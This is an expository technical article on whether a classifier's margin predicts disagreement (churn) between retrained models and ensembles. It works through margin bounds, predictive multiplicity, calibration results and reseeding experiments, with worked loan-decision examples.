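# Does a classifier's margin predict whether retrained models and ensembles will agree?

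## What a margin is and what it means for retrained models to agree

A bank uses a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Some months later the bank trains a new version that is just as accurate overall, but it refuses a woman the old version approved, although her application hasn't changed. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, point to loans and medical treatment decisions as cases where such reversals matter, and note that they can happen even when the new model is more accurate on average.

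The bank would like to know in advance which decisions are likely to change. The easiest clue to get is the old model's margin, the gap between the probability of the class it chose and that of the runner-up. A decision at 51% against 49% looks likely to change, and one at 97% against 3% looks unlikely to. But the bank wants to predict what a different model will do, and the margin describes only the old one.

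Some decisions depend more than others on which data the model was trained on. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions (simple models that add up weighted features) on different subsamples of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting who will reoffend. For one person in the test set, all 100 models predicted reoffending. For another, about half did, so using one model picked at random would amount to tossing a coin.

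### From scores to margins

Most classifiers compute a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability.

Suppose the bank uses three classes (approve, refer to a loan officer, refuse) and an applicant's scores are 2.3, 2.2 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 9.97, 9.03 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, so the classifier picks "approve". The margin is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, and the logit margin, the same gap between raw scores, is 2.3 − 2.2 = 0.1. The confidence, the probability of the chosen class, is 0.50. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, depends on all the probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and 1.10 when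 three classes share it equally. This applicant's entropy is 0.86.

Usage varies between papers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) defines the margin as above but calls it "prediction confidence". It distinguishes this from the standard multi-class margin, which can't be computed for a new applicant because it depends on the true label.

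With two classes, the choice of measure doesn't affect how examples are ranked. If the larger probability is p, the margin is 2p − 1, so margin and confidence rise together. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that entropy falls steadily as the margin rises. The logit margin also gives the same order, but on a different scale. Logit margins of 5 and 10 correspond to nearly equal margins of 0.987 and 0.9999.

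With three classes the measures can part company. Applicant A below is the one just described; B and C are two more invented cases.

| Applicant | Probabilities | Margin | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

A is the most fragile decision by margin, and B is the most fragile by confidence. A is the safest of all by entropy, because the model gives one class almost no probability, even though the other two are nearly tied. A result about entropy therefore may not carry over to margins when a task has more than two classes, though it does when there are only two.

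All this assumes that the classifier picks the most probable class. A lender might instead approve only applicants with at least an 80% probability of repaying. An applicant at 79% then has a margin of 0.58 but is just below the cutoff, so the gap to the cutoff is more useful than the margin.

Distance to the decision boundary is a different quantity. It measures how far an input would have to move to reach a point where the top two classes tie. For a linear model with two classes, the distance equals the logit margin divided by the length of the weight vector. A logit margin of 1 therefore means a distance of 1 if the weight vector has length 1, but 0.1 if it has length 10. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that several models may agree on an input while their boundaries all pass very close to it.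 Their score takes the gap between the predicted probability and one half, which is half the margin as defined here, and subtracts the average change in the output under small perturbations of the input.

A margin also depends on both the model and the case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) describes two models of nearly equal quality that make identical yes-or-no decisions on a small artificial dataset. For one example, the first model puts the risk at 9.3% and the second at 40%. Both models predict "no", but their margins are 0.81 and 0.20. Anyone using the margin as a warning would have treated this example quite differently depending on which model they had.

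### Flips, churn and equally good models

A flip is a test case on which two models choose different classes, and churn is the share of test cases that flip. Both terms depend only on the final decision. With two classes, a change in a class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip, but a change from 0.9 to 0.6 is not.

With many retrained models, we can measure disagreement on each case. If k out of B models approve an applicant and the rest refuse, the share of model pairs that disagree is 2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1)). For 100 models, this share is zero when they are unanimous, 0.18 when they split 90 to 10 and just over 0.5 when they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues report one minus this share as "self-consistency". The average share of model pairs that disagree, taken over all cases, equals the average churn over all pairs of models. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample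 prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, compute churn this way from the 45 pairs formed by ten retrained models.

Whether a case flips depends on the size of the score gap and how much the gap varies between training runs. The spread is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, for the same two classes on the same input. With a gap of 1, a flip is unlikely if the spread is 0.1 but quite possible if the spread is 2. A single model's margin doesn't directly measure the spread, which is much of the reason margins are hard to use.

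Reversals are troubling partly because they can happen even when the new model is no better than the old one. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a small example with 100 cases, in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers, each of which performs as well as any linear classifier can on those cases.

| Group of 25 | True class | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
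|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | − | − | − | − | **+** |
| b | + | + | + | **−** | + |
| c | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| d | − | **+** | − | − | − |

Each model gets one group wrong (in bold) and is 75% accurate. Any two models disagree on 50 cases. For each of the 100 cases, at least one model makes a different decision from the others. Because the models are equally accurate, accuracy can't be used to choose between their decisions.

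Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions on individual cases. They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching from the baseline to a single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

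The competing models come from the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose performance is within a fixed tolerance of a reference model. Thousands of near-optimal models could make the same decisions, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the number of such models and their disagreement as separate things. Nobody can list the whole set for neural networks, so Banerjee and colleagues approximate it with 100 trained models whose error is within three percentage points of the best one. A sample like this can miss the models that disagree most, so it is better suited to estimating typical churn than the worst case.

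Accuracy does limit churn. When two models choose different classes for a case, at least one of them is wrong. Churn therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, a bound that Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove. Models 1 and 2 in the table reach this bound, with 25% error each and 50% churn.

With two classes, churn exactly equals the sum of the two models' error rates minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. In an example from Watson-Daniels and colleagues' paper on churn, two models have accuracies of 90% and 91%. Churn is 19% if they share no errors and 1% if the weaker model also makes all of the better model's errors. Real models tend to differ much less than the upper bound set by the sum of their error rates. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' models were about 76% accurate and could have differed on 48% of pictures, but differed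 on about 15%. The bound can't be used to identify which pictures those are.

### Agreement, calibration and correctness

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among applicants to whom it gives a 60% chance of repaying, about 60% repay. The usual test sorts predictions into bins, measures the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.

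Cooper and colleagues point out that calibration compares a model's predictions with outcomes and doesn't measure how far other models from the same training process would agree. Suppose the available data cannot distinguish between 100 applicants, 60 of whom will repay. Every retrained model might give each applicant a 0.6 probability of repaying. The models would then be perfectly calibrated on this group and make the same decision about every applicant, even though the margin is only 0.2. The margin is low because repayment is uncertain, although the next model's prediction is not.

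The same 100 applicants illustrate a stable error, a wrong decision on which the retrained models agree. All the models approve all 100 applicants, and 40 of the applicants default. Prastalo and Jablonka write that on a measure of churn, "a stably wrong model looks identical to a stably right one". In the two-class formula above, churn leaves out exactly the errors that two models share. A margin could therefore predict flips very well and still miss these errors.

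### Scoring a predictor of flips

To test whether the margin predicts agreement, we can sort cases by one model's margin and check which ones flip in another model. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants flip, with 40 of the flips among the 100 applicants with the lowest margins, 30 among the next 200, and 10 among the remaining 700.

The most direct way to report the result is to give the flip rate in each margin band, here 40%, 15% and 1.4%. Anyone who wants to set a threshold needs these rates. A related figure is the share of all flips that fall in the lowest-margin tenth of examples, which is 50% here and would be 10% if the examples were ordered at random.

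AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped case has a lower margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, with ties counting as half. A random ordering scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The three bands above give about 0.85, even though 60 of the 100 lowest-margin applicants kept their decision and half the flips occurred outside that group. When there are many retrained models, researchers can instead use a rank correlation, which compares the order of cases by margin with their order by disagreement. A value near −1 means that disagreement falls steadily as the margin rises.

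These scores have upper limits, however good the margin is. If 20% of cases flip, the tenth with the lowest margins cannot contain more than half of the flips. In Prastalo and Jablonka's two-class chemistry tests, the tenth of molecules with the highest entropy held between 21% and 47% of flips, and a ranking based on one extra retraining did better. The 21% came from the dataset with the most churn, 21.8%. On that dataset, no tenth of the cases could have held much more than a quarter of the flips, because ten models can split at most five against five, which makes 25 of the 45 pairs disagree. Chance also limits the AUROC. A case on which retrained models split evenly will flip in only about half of all pairs, so even knowing the split exactly would not give an AUROC of 1 against a single new model.

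### How the other model can differ

Models trained for the same task can differ for several reasons. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, trace the differences between good models to choices about data, architecture, training settings and random seeds. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes choices made while building a model from noise in the data and randomness in training.

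The mildest change is reseeding, which means training again on the same data with new random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Resampling also changes the data, often by using a bootstrap, a sample drawn with replacement from the original training set. Each bootstrap contains about 63% of the original examples, and two bootstraps have about 40% of the originals in common, so the two models learn from noticeably different data. A developer may also change the model family, for example from logistic regression to a set of decision trees, which changes the kind of boundary the model can draw.

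For language models, retraining can also mean repeating the fine-tuning run, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further for one task. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments with BERT, a language model, every run starts from the same pretrained network, so the runs have far more in common than two networks trained from scratch. The seed sets the initial weights of a new final layer, the order of the data and which units are randomly switched off during training.

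Finally, the user may be replacing an ensemble, which averages several models' probabilities or counts their votes. An ensemble has its own margin, and we compare it with a second ensemble from the same training procedure. Averaging makes the result more stable, but Banerjee and colleagues point out that two small ensembles can still classify the same input differently.

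## What can be proved about margins and changed decisions

If two models choose different classes for the same input, their probabilities must differ by at least an amount that grows with their margins. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and holds for any two classifiers, regardless of their training data or method. Predicting whether retraining will change a decision is harder, because the answer depends on how much retraining changes the model.

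### The margin bound

Suppose model 1 picks class a and model 2 picks class b. Write P₁(a) for the probability that model 1 gives to a, and so on. Model 1's margin, γ₁, is the gap between a and its runner-up. The runner-up is at least as probable as b, so

P₁(a) − P₁(b) ≥ γ₁.

For the same reason, P₂(b) − P₂(a) ≥ γ₂. Adding the two lines and regrouping gives

[P₁(a) − P₂(a)] + [P₂(b) − P₁(b)] ≥ γ₁ + γ₂.

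The left side is the fall in a's probability plus the rise in b's. Let T be the absolute change in probability between the models on this input, summed over all classes. T is at least as large as the left side, so a flip requires T ≥ γ₁ + γ₂.

For example, the bank's old model gives an applicant probabilities of 0.70 for "approve" and 0.30 for "refuse", and the new one gives 0.45 and 0.55. The margins are 0.40 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50. Each probability changed by 0.25, so T is also 0.50. With two classes, the sum of the margins equals T whenever the decision changes, but with three, T can be larger. If a new model gives applicant A from the earlier table 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 instead of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the decision changes from "approve" to "refer". Both margins are 0.05, so they add up to 0.10, but T is 0.20.

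Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove a looser version in their Lemma 2: churn cannot exceed the share of cases where T is greater than the smaller of the two margins. Their proof implies that at a flip T is at least as large as each margin, but the lemma uses only the smaller one. Suppose the new model had given the applicant 0.55 and 0.45. The margins would again be 0.40 and 0.10, and T would be 0.30. Lemma 2 does not rule out a flip here, because 0.30 is more than 0.10, but the sum of the margins does, because 0.30 is less than 0.50.

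Before retraining, the bank knows only γ₁. Since γ₂ can't be negative, a flip still requires T ≥ γ₁, and at least one class's probability must change by γ₁/2 or more. An applicant with a margin of 0.40 therefore keeps the same decision unless some probability changes by at least 0.20. The same algebra works for raw scores and the logit margin.

The bank can't use this guarantee to forecast whether a decision will change, because it can calculate T only once it has the new model, and by then it can compare the two decisions directly. A large T also doesn't mean that the decision will flip. If the probability of "approve" rises from 0.55 to 0.95, T is 0.80, eight times the old margin, but the decision is the same.

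Lemma 2 suggests that churn can be reduced by raising the margins or by bringing the models' probabilities closer together. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried both. They first used a training penalty that favours concentrated probabilities, and so larger margins, which cut churn on ImageNet only from 15.2% to 14.9%. They also trained two networks together, penalizing differences between their probabilities, and kept one of them, which cut churn to 11.5%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image benchmark, churn fell from 26.8% to 26.6% with the first method and to 17.7% with the second. Joint training also raised accuracy, by about three percentage points on CIFAR-100, which may explain part of the reduction in churn. The small effect of larger margins alone makes sense, because if both models become more confident in the classes they already prefer, their margins grow, but so does T wherever they disagree.

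### Limiting the difference in advance

The bound would be more useful if the bank had a limit on T before retraining. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove limits on a related quantity, the average squared difference between the outputs of two independently trained models. They start from an identity. If f₁ and f₂ are the two models, f̄ is their average and MSE is mean squared error, then

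average squared difference = 2 × [MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄)].

To check it on one applicant who repaid (a label of 1), take outputs of 0.70 and 0.45. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.3025, and the average output, 0.575, has a squared error of 0.1806. The right side is then 0.0625, which is the square of the 0.25 difference between the outputs. So if averaging two models' outputs barely reduces the error below the average of their separate errors, the outputs must be close.

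The next step is to limit how accurate the average of two models can be. Averaging two neural networks with n internal nodes each gives a network with 2n nodes, which can't beat the best network of that size. If both networks are the best possible for their size, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the drop in error from the best n-node network to the best 2n-node one. A developer can estimate that drop by doubling the network's size and measuring the change in error on held-out data. Eaton and colleagues prove similar limits for regression trees and for two ways of combining many models.

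Suppose doubling the network's size lowers the error from 0.1500 to 0.1475. The average squared difference is then at most 0.01. In a two-class task, a case with a margin of at least 0.8 can flip only if its probability moves by at least 0.4, a squared difference of 0.16. So at most 0.01/0.16, or about 6%, of all cases can have a margin that large and flip. For a margin of 0.2, the same calculation gives 100%, which is no limit. The result also depends on training finding a network close to the best of its size, which nobody can ensure for real networks. Researchers have proved other guarantees for fine-tuned language models and for ensembles, but those also depend on assumptions about how much retrained models vary.

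### Mean and spread

A simple probability model shows what a forecast would need. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular system. Suppose the bank retrains its model many times and records, for one applicant, the raw score for "approve" minus the raw score for "refuse". Assume that these gaps follow a normal distribution with mean m, above zero, and spread s. A retrained model refuses the applicant when its gap is below zero, which happens with probability

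p = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two retrained models disagree when one approves and the other refuses, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

Here are two more invented applicants, D and E.

| | Applicant D | Applicant E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, m | 2 | 0.5 |
| Spread, s | 3 | 0.2 |
| Margin at the mean gap | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Chance that a retrained model refuses | 25% | 0.6% |
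| Chance that two retrained models disagree | 38% | 1.2% |

D has three times E's margin, but two models are about thirty times as likely to disagree about D. Under these assumptions, the chance of disagreement depends only on the ratio of m to s. If every applicant had the same spread, ranking them by mean gap would also rank them by stability. The ranking goes wrong when some applicants have a much larger spread than others.

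Real score gaps may not be normally distributed. If half of all training runs gave a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 5, no run would refuse the applicant, but the formula would give a 14% chance of refusal. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) therefore compares the whole distribution of the logit gap across runs of one network design, instead of counting only changed decisions.

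The bank also faces a more basic problem, which is that it has seen only one model. It knows one gap, g, and not the mean. Suppose it considers every value of m equally plausible before seeing g, which statisticians call a flat prior. Having seen g, it should expect m to lie around g with standard deviation s. The next model's gap will then vary around m, again with standard deviation s. The two variances add up to 2s², so the chance that the next model makes a different decision is

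Φ(−g/(s√2)).

If the bank's one model gave D a gap of 2, the chance of a flip is 32%, compared with 25% if 2 were known to be the mean. For E, with an observed gap of 0.5, the chance is 3.9%, compared with 0.6% if 0.5 were known to be the mean. The table gives the same comparison for other ratios.

| Gap ÷ spread | Flip chance if the gap is the known mean | Flip chance if it comes from one model |
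|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 36% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The correction matters most for the decisions that look safest. Even the last column can understate the chance of a flip, because a flat prior ignores how the mean gaps are distributed across applicants. Suppose they are scattered around zero with standard deviation s. An observed gap of 2s is then probably large partly by luck, and the best estimate of its mean is s. The chance of a flip is 21%, compared with 7.9% under the flat prior.

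### How many records a probability rests on

All of these formulas use the spread, which can't be calculated from the margin but can be derived from statistical theory for simple models. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into groups and approves a group if more than half of its past members repaid. The true repayment rate is 55% in each of two groups, but the bank has 100 records for one and 10,000 for the other. With n records, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.55 × 0.45/n), or about 0.05 for the small group and 0.005 for the large one.

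With 100 records, the estimate is on average about one standard error above the cutoff. In about 16% of new samples of 100 records, it would fall below one half and the bank would refuse the whole group. With 10,000 records, the cutoff is ten standard errors away, and the decision would almost never flip. Yet both groups have the same stated probability, 0.55, and the same margin, 0.10. The 16% applies if 0.55 is the true share. If 0.55 is only the estimate from the first sample, correcting for having seen one model raises the chance to 24%.

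Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, extend this idea to regression models, where few people share exactly the same record. They ask how many patients identical to a given one would yield an average outcome as uncertain as the model's prediction, and they call that number the effective sample size, n*. In logistic regression, their formula implies that a patient with predicted probability r has a spread, on the logit scale, of

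s = 1/√(n* r(1 − r)).

They applied the method to 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 arrived at hospital in shock. In a logistic regression on age and shock, the effective sample sizes for those 28 ranged from about 22 to 56. Suppose two invented patients both have a predicted probability of 0.60, but one has an effective sample size of 28 and the other 1,000. Their spreads are then 0.39 and 0.065. The chance that a model trained on a new sample puts the probability below one half is about 23% for the first patient and negligible for the second.

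For logistic regression, one trained model and its data are enough to estimate the gap and the spread, but the estimate holds only if the model has the right form. As the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, the effective sample size grows without limit, even for patients unlike any in the data. For some patients it exceeded the study's 1,214 patients. Such patients have large margins and look very stable because the model extends its curve to places where it has few observations. Refitting the same kind of model would extend the curve in the same way, but a different kind of model might not.

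In a simulation on ovarian cancer risk, models agreed more when they were trained on more data. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compares the predictions of 100 models, each fitted to a different random sample, for 100 new patients. The middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates covered an average range of 0.22 with 400 patients in each training sample and 0.04 with 10,000. This is about the reduction expected in theory, where 25 times as much data cuts the spread to a fifth. When the cutoff for recommending surgery was a 10% risk, an average of 6% of the models trained on the smaller samples differed from the majority decision about a patient, compared with 1% of those trained on the larger samples. Tree-based models varied more, and their variation shrank more slowly as the samples grew.

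Calibration stayed roughly the same at all these sample sizes, so checking it would not have shown that individual decisions were much less stable with 400 patients.

### What calibration implies

The calibration of votes across many models nevertheless has a proven link to disagreement. The models differ only in their random choices or training samples, and an applicant's vote share is the share of models that approve the applicant. Vote shares are calibrated if, at every level, they match the share of applicants who repay, so that, for example, 70% of the applicants approved by 70% of the models repay. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the vote shares are calibrated, the expected churn between two of the models equals their expected error rate.

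With two classes, the proof groups applicants by the share q of models that approve them. Within a group, two models picked at random disagree about each applicant with probability 2q(1 − q). Because the shares are calibrated, a fraction q of the group repay and the rest default. A random model is wrong about each applicant who repays with probability 1 − q and about each who defaults with probability q, so its expected error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.7, the disagreement rate and the expected error are both 42%. The two are equal in every group, so they are equal overall.

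If the vote shares are only roughly calibrated, the difference between churn and error is at most the total calibration error, which adds up the deviations over all vote shares. Jiang and colleagues tested this with sets of 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark.

| What differed between the networks | Error | Churn | Difference (points) | Calibration error (points) |
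|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 | 10.1 |

Churn was close to error even when the networks had seen the same data. Developers can therefore estimate error without labels by training two networks and counting how often they disagree. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error on average if vote shares are calibrated, but they do not prove that vote shares will be calibrated. For many individual pictures, disagreement is larger than error, and for many others, including stable errors, it is smaller.

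Calibrated probabilities in each model don't guarantee calibrated votes. In the earlier example of 100 applicants with a 0.6 probability of repaying, the probabilities were calibrated, but every model approved everyone, so churn was zero even though the error rate was 40%.

In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) proves that methods that learn well from noisy labels should show this kind of gap. As their accuracy approaches the best achievable, churn falls to zero, but error falls only to the minimum that the noise allows. In an artificial task where that minimum was 15%, random forests (large sets of decision trees that vote) had 15.4% error and 1.4% churn when trained on independent samples. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, had 27% error and 30% churn. Each copied label carries the noise of one example,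 so the rule's predictions vary about as much as the labels do, and churn is close to error. A forest has less churn because it averages most of the noise away. Nikolaou concludes that churn tracks the error above the unavoidable minimum, not the total error.

Churn also depends on what varies between training runs. Retraining a nearest-neighbour rule on the same data doesn't change its predictions, so changing only the seed would produce no churn, even with the 27% error.

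Calibrated votes also make some variation between training runs unavoidable. Consider again the cases on which a share q of runs votes for one class. Whether a random run classifies one of them correctly is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance q(1 − q), which is half the group's error rate. If the tosses for the n cases in a test set are independent, the measured error rate has variance

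error rate/(2n).

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, proves this for two classes, with an extra term for genuine differences in quality between runs. With 10,000 test cases and a 10% error rate, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, each made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and its predictions closely matched the measured variation (R² = 0.996). For k classes, the proof gives only a lower limit on the variance, the error rate divided by nk.

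Jordan also trained the same network 60,000 times on the full ten-class task, changing only the random choices. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, twice the lower limit of 0.075. One picture was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, so in 46% of random pairs of runs, one run would be right about it and the other wrong. Although the runs made some of their mistakes on different pictures, Jordan estimates that their accuracy on the whole population of similar pictures was almost equal, with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

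This variation is unavoidable only when the votes are calibrated and the models make errors. Jordan found that a regularised linear model, which reaches nearly the same solution whatever the seed, varied by less than 0.01 points.

Neither result allows the bank to treat one model's confidence as a measure of stability. Both depend on the share of models that choose a class, whereas confidence is one model's estimate of how likely that class is to be correct. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the proof about churn and error works for any calibrated probabilities, including those of a single network. For a single network, "churn" means the disagreement between two labels drawn at random from its probabilities. For the 100 applicants with a probability of 0.6, two random draws would disagree 48% of the time. But the bank always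 picks the more probable class, and the retrained models in the example never disagree, so the 48% comes entirely from uncertainty about who will repay.

Kirsch and Gal also raise two practical objections. First, checking whether votes are calibrated on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Second, in their experiments, ensembles were less well calibrated on inputs where their members disagreed more, even when the data resembled the training data. The assumption behind the equality is therefore least reliable for the inputs most likely to flip.

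### Margins and distance to the boundary

Distance to the decision boundary is an alternative to the margin, since a small shift in the boundary affects only the inputs close to it. For a linear model with two classes, this distance is the logit margin divided by a constant, so the two measures rank inputs identically. With more classes, the divisor is the distance between the weight vectors of the two competing classes, so the rankings can differ. For example, a margin of 2 gives a distance of 0.5 if the weight vectors are 4 apart, while a margin of 1 gives a distance of 1 if they are 1 apart. The rankings are guaranteed to match only if all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart.

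In most deep networks, the final layer is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. The formula therefore gives the distance in feature space, and the earlier layers may stretch some regions of the input space more than others. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model margin-consistent if ordering inputs by logit margin gives the same order as their distance from the boundary in input space. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for any chosen distance, some cutoff on the logit margin separates the inputs within that distance of the boundary from the rest. If one input is closer to the boundary than another but has a larger logit margin, any cutoff that flags the closer input also flags the other.

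Limiting how fast a network's output can change does not ensure margin consistency. If the logit margin can change by at most 10 per unit of movement in the input, a logit margin of 1 guarantees that the decision boundary is at least 0.1 away. But a small logit margin does not guarantee that the boundary is close, because the output may be nearly flat around that input. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the earlier layers preserve distances, up to a common scale, in the directions that lead towards the boundary.

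Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 image networks, all trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pictures. They compared the ranking of pictures by logit margin with the ranking by distance to the decision boundary, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, but only 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. The logit margin was also good at identifying pictures that a barely visible change could push into another class, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 for the 30 networks and 0.67 and 0.83 for the other two. These findings may not carry over to networks without such training. Ngnawé and colleagues caution that the distances may mean little in the most fragile networks, where every picture lies close to a boundary.

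Even in a perfectly margin-consistent network, the distance to the boundary describes what happens when the input moves and the model stays fixed. When the bank retrains its model, the boundary moves instead, often further in some places than in others. The two invented patients with a predicted probability of 0.60 are equally far from the boundary of the same logistic regression, but the spread for one is six times as large as for the other.

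## Experiments that repeat training on the same data

Reseeded models all learn from the same examples, so the bank can use them to find out how many of its decisions depend on the training process.

In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five image benchmarks, varying the initial weights, the order of the pictures, and the random cropping and mirroring. The benchmarks were the three already described, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals).

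| Benchmark | Accuracy | Churn | Flip rate when the first model is right | Flip rate when the first model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

On each benchmark, accuracy varied across the ten runs with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, so it barely reflected these differences. Accuracy also predicts churn poorly across benchmarks. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks were within three points of each other in accuracy, but the CIFAR-100 networks had nearly twice the churn.

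Wrong decisions flip much more often than right ones, partly because there are fewer of them. On CIFAR-10, the first model is right and the second wrong on about 2.5% of pictures. The models are equally accurate, so the reverse also happens on about 2.5%. But the first group comes from the 94% of pictures that the first model gets right, and the second from the 6% it gets wrong. In the remaining flips, about 0.8% of pictures, both models are wrong and choose different classes.

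By these figures, when one CIFAR-10 network misclassifies a picture, a retrained network gets it right about 41% of the time, picks a different wrong class 13% of the time and repeats the error 46% of the time. On ImageNet, the shares are 19%, 26% and 55%.

The bank can't use these flip rates directly because it doesn't know which of its decisions are wrong. It could use the margin instead if most flips were near-ties, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues doubt that they are. They divided each network's probabilities by its largest one, then took half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks. This measure averaged 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet, and they conclude that churn isn't just the result of small changes in nearly equal probabilities.

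That evidence is indirect, because the average includes the pictures that didn't flip. On ImageNet, 85% of pictures kept their class, and changes in their probabilities could account for much of the 35%. Flip rates by margin band would be direct evidence, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues don't report any. They do show sample pictures that five networks all classified correctly but with very different probabilities for the right class. For such pictures, one network's margin is a poor predictor of the next network's margin.

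### Where the randomness comes from

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the sources of randomness separately, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and five runs per setting. When all the sources varied, churn on an ordinary processor (CPU) was 8.0%. They then fixed the initial weights, the sequence of pictures (including the random cropping and mirroring), or both. They repeated the test on a GPU, the chip developers normally use to train networks.

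| Held fixed | Churn on a CPU | Churn on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Sequence of pictures | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

With both fixed, a CPU produces the same network every time. A GPU does many additions in parallel and can combine them in a different order on each run, which changes how the results are rounded. The weights of two GPU runs diverged within 100 training steps. By the end of training, these rounding differences had led to 3.7% churn, nearly half the amount with everything free to vary.

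The effects of the different sources of randomness aren't additive. Fixing the initial weights removed about two points of churn and fixing the order of the pictures removed almost none, but fixing both on a CPU removed all eight. Training amplifies small differences, so any one remaining source can produce a lot of churn. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave nearly the same churn.

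*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* names the initial weights as the main source of disagreement, because varying them alone produced about as much disagreement as varying everything. But fixing them might not remove most of the disagreement, since ambiguity in the same experiments reached about 50% and was similar whichever source varied.

The bank could bring churn to zero by fixing every seed and training on a CPU. But its decisions would still depend just as much on chance, because it would only be repeating one random draw. To learn which applicants would get a different decision with another draw, it has to vary the seed.

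### Changing the margins to see if churn changes

The two methods that Bhojanapalli and colleagues used to reduce churn also test whether small margins cause flips. If they do, raising margins should prevent many flips. The entropy penalty, which favours concentrated probabilities, barely reduced churn on ImageNet, even though it raised margins there. It cut churn by only 0.2 points on SVHN and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Churn fell most on iNaturalist, where it went from 27.0% to 25.8% and accuracy rose by almost two points.

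Even these small gains may overstate the penalty's benefit, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried ten strengths and reported the one with the least churn. They also tested a second penalty that raises margins in a slightly different way, and churn rose a little on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

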